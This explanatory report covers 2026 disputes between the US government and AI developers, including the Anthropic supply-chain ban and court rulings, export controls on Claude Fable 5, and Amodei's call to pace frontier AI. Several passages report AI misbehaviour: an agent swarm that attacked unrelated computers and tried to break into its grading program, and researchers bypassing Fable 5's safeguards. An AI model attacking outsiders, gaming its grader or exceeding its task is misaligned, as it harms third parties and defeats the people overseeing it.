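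The phrase "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does. A system that compiled profiles of millions of Americans from data bought in bulk might be legal. Hegseth's appeal to democracy is weaker here than it is for weapons used abroad, because Congress wrote the relevant laws before such profiling was practical, so the lack of a ban does not mean that voters approved of it. A gap in the law also does not give a company the right to decide for everyone. Anthropic claimed only the right not to sell its product for these purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

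### The ban on Anthropic

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He also forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

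The Pentagon prepared its written reasons afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws.

Government agencies began removing Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the conflict also brought a surge in public use of Claude. This may have offset some of the commercial damage, but a less well-known supplier could hardly count on the same effect.

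### How other developers acted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban. OpenAI said the two had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

The Pentagon therefore still had access to AI after Anthropic's refusal. The refusal may not have prevented the uses Anthropic objected to, since that depends on what the other companies' contracts allow. Developers competing for government work have a strong incentive to accept terms a rival has refused, particularly after seeing what happened to the rival.

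Many people in the industry nevertheless supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In the California case, contractors' associations said their members feared similar treatment.

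### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin's case in California concerned a 2010 law that defines such a risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She suspended the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

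The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government. It also found that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Lin saw no evidence for this and called the justification for the measures "slim". She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

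The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend it, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

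According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require hostile intent, and that it was enough for Hegseth to have reasonably judged Claude to be a risk. The majority resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require malice. The two courts could both be right about the laws they interpreted, but they conflict on the Constitution, since the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

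The appeals court and Judge Lin also drew different conclusions from what seem to be the same events. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited an objection by Anthropic to a possible military operation. In Judge Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. A judge who defers to the government on security will treat such incidents as signs of a real risk, but one who examines the government's motives may conclude that it used them as a pretext.

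The government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of military contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors using Anthropic's models still risk breaching their government contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Jake Sullivan, who under Biden had called for as large a technological lead as possible. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China, which makes the rivalry an argument against the ban as well as for it.

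The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant one. That same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much wider than the two Judge Lin identified as the cause of the dispute.

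### The June executive order

The government's power over the release of models grew out of concern about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to new models before release. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

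He signed a revised order on 2 June, which cut the period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a system with three main steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
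2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can use it to protect important systems such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The order says that officials refuse to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing by order anyway, because he would have needed a new or existing law that gave him the power, and the order did not rely on one.

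### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing legal power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and limited the closely related Mythos 5 to approved users. Amazon researchers had since found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to block. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the ban.

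Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, which in effect turned the export control into a general ban. The department has long restricted exports of software such as encryption tools, but usually for defined uses, such as weapons development. This order covered whole models, regardless of what foreigners used them for.

The flaw's severity is disputed. Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and thinks the information Fable 5 revealed would help defenders far more than attackers. But a White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only "after begging them for hours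 to work with us". The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew of one.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In his letter ending the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

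### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming the "long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to get wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved the wider release.

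Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He explains his reasoning in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The government was now doing all three for frontier AI. No law required OpenAI to agree, but the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to shut down two models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order.

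Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order the start of an involuntary preapproval system. One could object that a company can still release a model without asking, and that one delayed launch is not yet a system. It will become clearer how far the government can push companies if a developer refuses a request and the government has to decide whether to use export controls again.

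The government's interventions are also hard to reconcile with its warnings about China. RANE argues that limits on American models could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. The limits seem likely to help sales more than development. By ChinaTalk's reasoning about delayed releases, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to copy the American models. But a foreign company that lost Fable 5 at 90 minutes' notice might well want a Chinese model it can run on its own computers.

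### What the public, Congress and the courts could check

Officials published very little about how they reached these decisions.

| Government action | Power used | What the public could see | What officials withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic in military contracts | Two procurement laws | Posts by Trump and Hegseth | The written reasons, until Anthropic sued |
| Early access to new models | Executive order | The order | The finished framework and the classified test |
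| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Statements by Anthropic and press reports | The evidence of danger and the criteria for acting |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None, since it was a request | Statements by OpenAI | The standard the model had to meet |

The Center for American Progress reports that the government completed the framework for early access in early August but declined to publish it. Conner found in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. There is some reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it could show hackers what to look for and help developers train their models to score below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who decides, how long a decision can take and how a company can appeal. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that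 most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so even the people who build a model may not know how the government judges it.

The courts were a real check on the ban. They made the Pentagon hand over its reasons, and Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the other designation stayed in force for the more than six months the D.C. Circuit took to rule on it. The June export order lasted only 19 days, so a court would have had to act even faster than Judge Lin did to make much difference. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request on GPT-5.6, which left a court little to review. The executive order also states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

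Congress received some information but had little influence. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees, and he sent them letters. The law allowed him to exclude Anthropic only if no milder measure would do, but he did not say in the letters which milder measures he had considered. Several senators have asked the administration for details of the early-access framework. Members have also introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress could have demanded hearings without a new law.

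### Amodei's alternative

Amodei's plan for outside testing would also let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month as the executive order, welcomes the order as a small step towards a greater role for government. Amodei bases his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The plan would apply to every model above a threshold of computing power.

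Amodei's plan would cover a case like that of Fable 5, because cyberattacks are one of the four dangers listed in it. The procedure would differ in that developers would know in advance which models need testing, and a government that blocked one would have to base its decision on an outside assessment. Tests would also be compulsory, whereas under the executive order a developer can in principle decline to take part. Amodei is asking for more regulation than Trump's order provides, but with less freedom for officials to decide each case as they like.

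His plan calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but does not say what form this should take, or whether a judge could overturn a block. It would also leave in place the powers the government used in 2026. Unless Congress limited those too, a president who could not block a model under the new law might use export controls instead. To close this gap, the Center for American Progress proposes letting the government restrict a model temporarily but requiring, whichever law it uses, disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

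The plan would do even less about the Pentagon dispute, which was about how a model could be used, not whether it was safe to release. Amodei's separate proposal to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk is more relevant. If Congress adopted it, permission for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic, and the company would have less reason to insist on its own limit.

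### Fast intervention without a general slowdown

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within three days of its release. This weakens the claim that American officials cannot supervise AI companies, but speed is only part of competence. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had made no preparations and had not hired the necessary experts. In remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, he called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

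The government's willingness to intervene also does not mean that it favours slower AI development. It delayed particular releases because it feared hacking, and none of its measures limited how fast companies could train their next models. Trump weakened the executive order to protect the American lead, and in September he opposed a general slowdown. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control has little reason to be reassured by these events, since the order's test covers only cyber capabilities.

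Judge Lin's finding that officials punished a company for speaking in public is the most troubling one for trust in the government as a user of AI. The D.C. Circuit disagreed with her about retaliation, and its full bench may still take up the question. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans, because wanting the freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose is different from having such a plan.

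Both conflicts involved the same company and the same administration, so it is hard to generalize from them. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Anthropic had an unusually capable hacking model and was also suing the government. The order could have been a response to either. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the government would restrict other companies too, though OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. The difference might reflect favouritism, or only that OpenAI cooperated sooner. A better test would be how the government responded if researchers found a similar flaw in a publicly released model from a company on good terms with the White House.

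## The call to slow AI in September 2026 and the response

In June the Commerce Department held back two of Anthropic's models because it feared what hackers could do with them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. Within two days, the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed with him. The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. Trump thought it would help China, and Beijing thought it was meant to hold China back.

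### Why Amodei changed his mind

In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nine days later, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reported that his post had 172 million views.

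In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the danger.

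Two things persuaded Amodei that the time was needed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

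That is a forecast, and the incident did little economic damage. But the incident is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because nobody set out to make the agents attack outsiders. Amodei says less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

### Three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.

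Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact their findings. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies had let evaluators in by December but had not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

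The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with the easiest:

1. Ban AI assistance for biological weapons.
2. Test powerful models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment before release.
3. Set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
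4. Pause AI development altogether, which Amodei considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

His precedent for the speed limit is SALT, the talks that led to the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Sinha objects that satellite images could show how many launchers a country had, but cannot show what a data centre's computers are doing. He prefers as a precedent the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Embedded evaluators might be able to detect self-improvement, but only if Washington and Beijing each admitted inspectors whom the other trusted.

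### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He expects Chinese developers to take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could use that lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. He therefore supports tighter chip controls and action against distillation and the theft of models.

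Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds this argument vague. A country might lead in cyberattacks and trail in robotics, and building drones also requires factories, minerals and trained engineers. He is less fair when he accuses Amodei of assuming that Chinese AI would keep obeying the Chinese state, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that the AI might not obey.

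The plan has a timing problem. Amodei argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits, but he expects dangerous swarms within a year. Any slowdown during the period he worries about most would therefore have to come from the American companies and their government, and it could last no longer than the current American lead.

Sinha calls the essay a "Subversion document", after the case in the model by Roussel and colleagues in which the leader pauses and the laggard races on. In that model, he argues, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have that effect. He notes that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about incidents with Beijing. The comparison is not exact, since Amodei would not let the leader pause long enough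 to be overtaken. But Sinha identifies a point Amodei neglects, which is that Chinese leaders would have their own reason to slow down if they took the Hugging Face incident as seriously as Amodei does.

### Support from other companies

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised to do the same, according to the text in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also in favour. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

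These endorsements committed the companies to very little. Altman adopted one step of the plan, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Musk backed no particular policy. None of the endorsements specified a pace for AI development. According to Sinha, calls to Trump in August from Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator. The objection was that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

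### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Trump first rejected the call to slow AI while he was in Ireland, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On 14 September he called the whole thing a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in *Dario Is Right*, Grech 2026). House Speaker Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Amodei largely shares that fear but still wants to slow down, so the fear alone does not determine how fast AI should be developed.

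China's foreign ministry responded by alleging fearmongering. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing also dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". This was predictable, since Amodei had used the essay both to ask China to accept limits and to propose ways of keeping it behind. Chinese officials could object to those terms even if they believed AI was dangerous.

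Xi visited Washington less than two weeks later. According to the White House fact sheet reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with a further meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The AI channel could be valuable if a swarm of agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise take the attack for an act of war. Neither the channel nor the two presidents' November understanding on military AI limits what either side may build.

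As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and said some people put it at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Published measurements suggest a lead of six to nine months. If Trump's figure were right, Amodei's rule would allow a longer slowdown. Trump instead concluded that a country so far ahead has no reason to open its AI to its rival.

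### Who could make companies slow down

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want AI companies to police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position would gain from limits that preserved the current ranking. Amodei's motives matter less if someone else sets the limits. Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

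David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that their liability for damage already gave them a reason to prevent misalignment. Sinha replies that the swarm attacked outsiders rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers had little reason to leave. A lawsuit can compensate victims only after an attack, and no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. Sacks also leaves out the competition between the two companies. Either could slow down alone, but it would lose ground unless the other did too, which would take an agreement.

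Such an agreement could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, which is why Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regarded the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors. Separate statements on social media are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers good reason to keep executives from discussing anything as specific as a training schedule.

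Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. That is true of evaluators, whom each company can admit on its own, but a joint limit on speed would need one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such cooperation for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, since the companies would then not need to make a deal with each other. Either way, the second step depends on the government permitting or requiring a slowdown, and Trump had refused.

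What the White House offered was the voluntary accord of 29 September, the pledge that Trump called "morally binding". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls on what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use
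- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense one day. Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

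The accord brought Amodei's first step closer to normal practice, and he later cited it as support for embedded evaluators. It did not advance his second step, because none of the accord's four layers limits speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the ceremony, Trump repeated that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

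A government willing to slow AI would still have to decide what to limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A law could avoid measuring capability directly by setting a waiting time, as Amodei proposed next.

### Anthropic's delay and the second essay

Anthropic's own conduct came under attack before that. In the autumn someone leaked its private draft bill. thezvi's *AI #191* describes the bill as similar to the Frontier Act but weaker. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers criticized its decision in February to drop its unilateral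 commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei partly concedes the point about racing. He writes that a leading company is better placed to pull others towards safe practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to pass a law that provides for risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their capabilities. States could impose stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm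 they caused through carelessness. He also backs three bills aimed at restraining China.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People could study the new model during that time. The company could presumably continue research with its older models, so it would lose only the extra help from the new one. The rule is therefore much milder than a ban on training for the same period, but its effect would grow as AI did more of the research.

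Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself, with a 14-day wait and an exemption for safety work. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about it in October, and that only the company knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough to resume. But the article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

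Anthropic's delay in training its latest model probably has a tiny effect on AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and other companies are continuing their work. Google, for instance, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even if the company made no progress for six weeks, its models would improve almost 1.8 times as much in a year as they would have at the earlier pace.

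Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing what Anthropic could lose by waiting, while the forecasters estimated how much the delay would benefit everyone else. Both can be right, and together they explain why a company has so little reason to wait alone.

### Whom each side distrusts

The table compares the main positions by whom each person or government distrusts, and whom they would rely on instead.

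| Who | Distrusts | Would rely on | View on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Beijing, and companies left to themselves | Congress and outside evaluators | Slow down, but by no more than the lead |
| Altman | Any person or company with too much power | Outside evaluators | Supports pacing, without naming a speed |
| Trump | Beijing, and the motives of people who warn about AI | Himself and voluntary pledges | No slowdown |
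| Johnson | Beijing | The companies | No moratorium |
| Sacks | Calls for regulation from leading companies | Liability law | Companies that want to slow down are free to |
| Karpf | AI companies | Public regulation | Companies should not set it |
| Chinese government | Washington | Its own controls | No slowdown on American terms |

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement are left out because their shared distrust of Anthropic does not imply a common view on pace. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and they distrusted the company for different reasons.

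Amodei and Trump both distrust Beijing but disagree about the danger from American AI. Amodei thinks American companies could lose control of their own AI within a year or so, so he considers it worth giving up part of the lead over China to work on safety. Trump treats that fear as a hoax, so to him any time spent on it seems to help China. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face might bring the two men closer, but more evidence of Chinese hostility would not.

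It is odd that Amodei wants to give Washington power over AI models while he is fighting the Pentagon in court. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control its off switch. Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism in his June proposals, but he did not say how it would work. He seems to trust rules passed by Congress more than decisions by the president's appointees, but those appointees would still apply the rules unless Congress gave the job to a body they did not control.

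Beijing distrusts American intentions, and probably still would even if Chinese leaders came to share Amodei's fear of losing control of AI. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he clearly said yes, he would be telling Beijing that he was asking for restraint because of the danger, and not only to protect the American lead.
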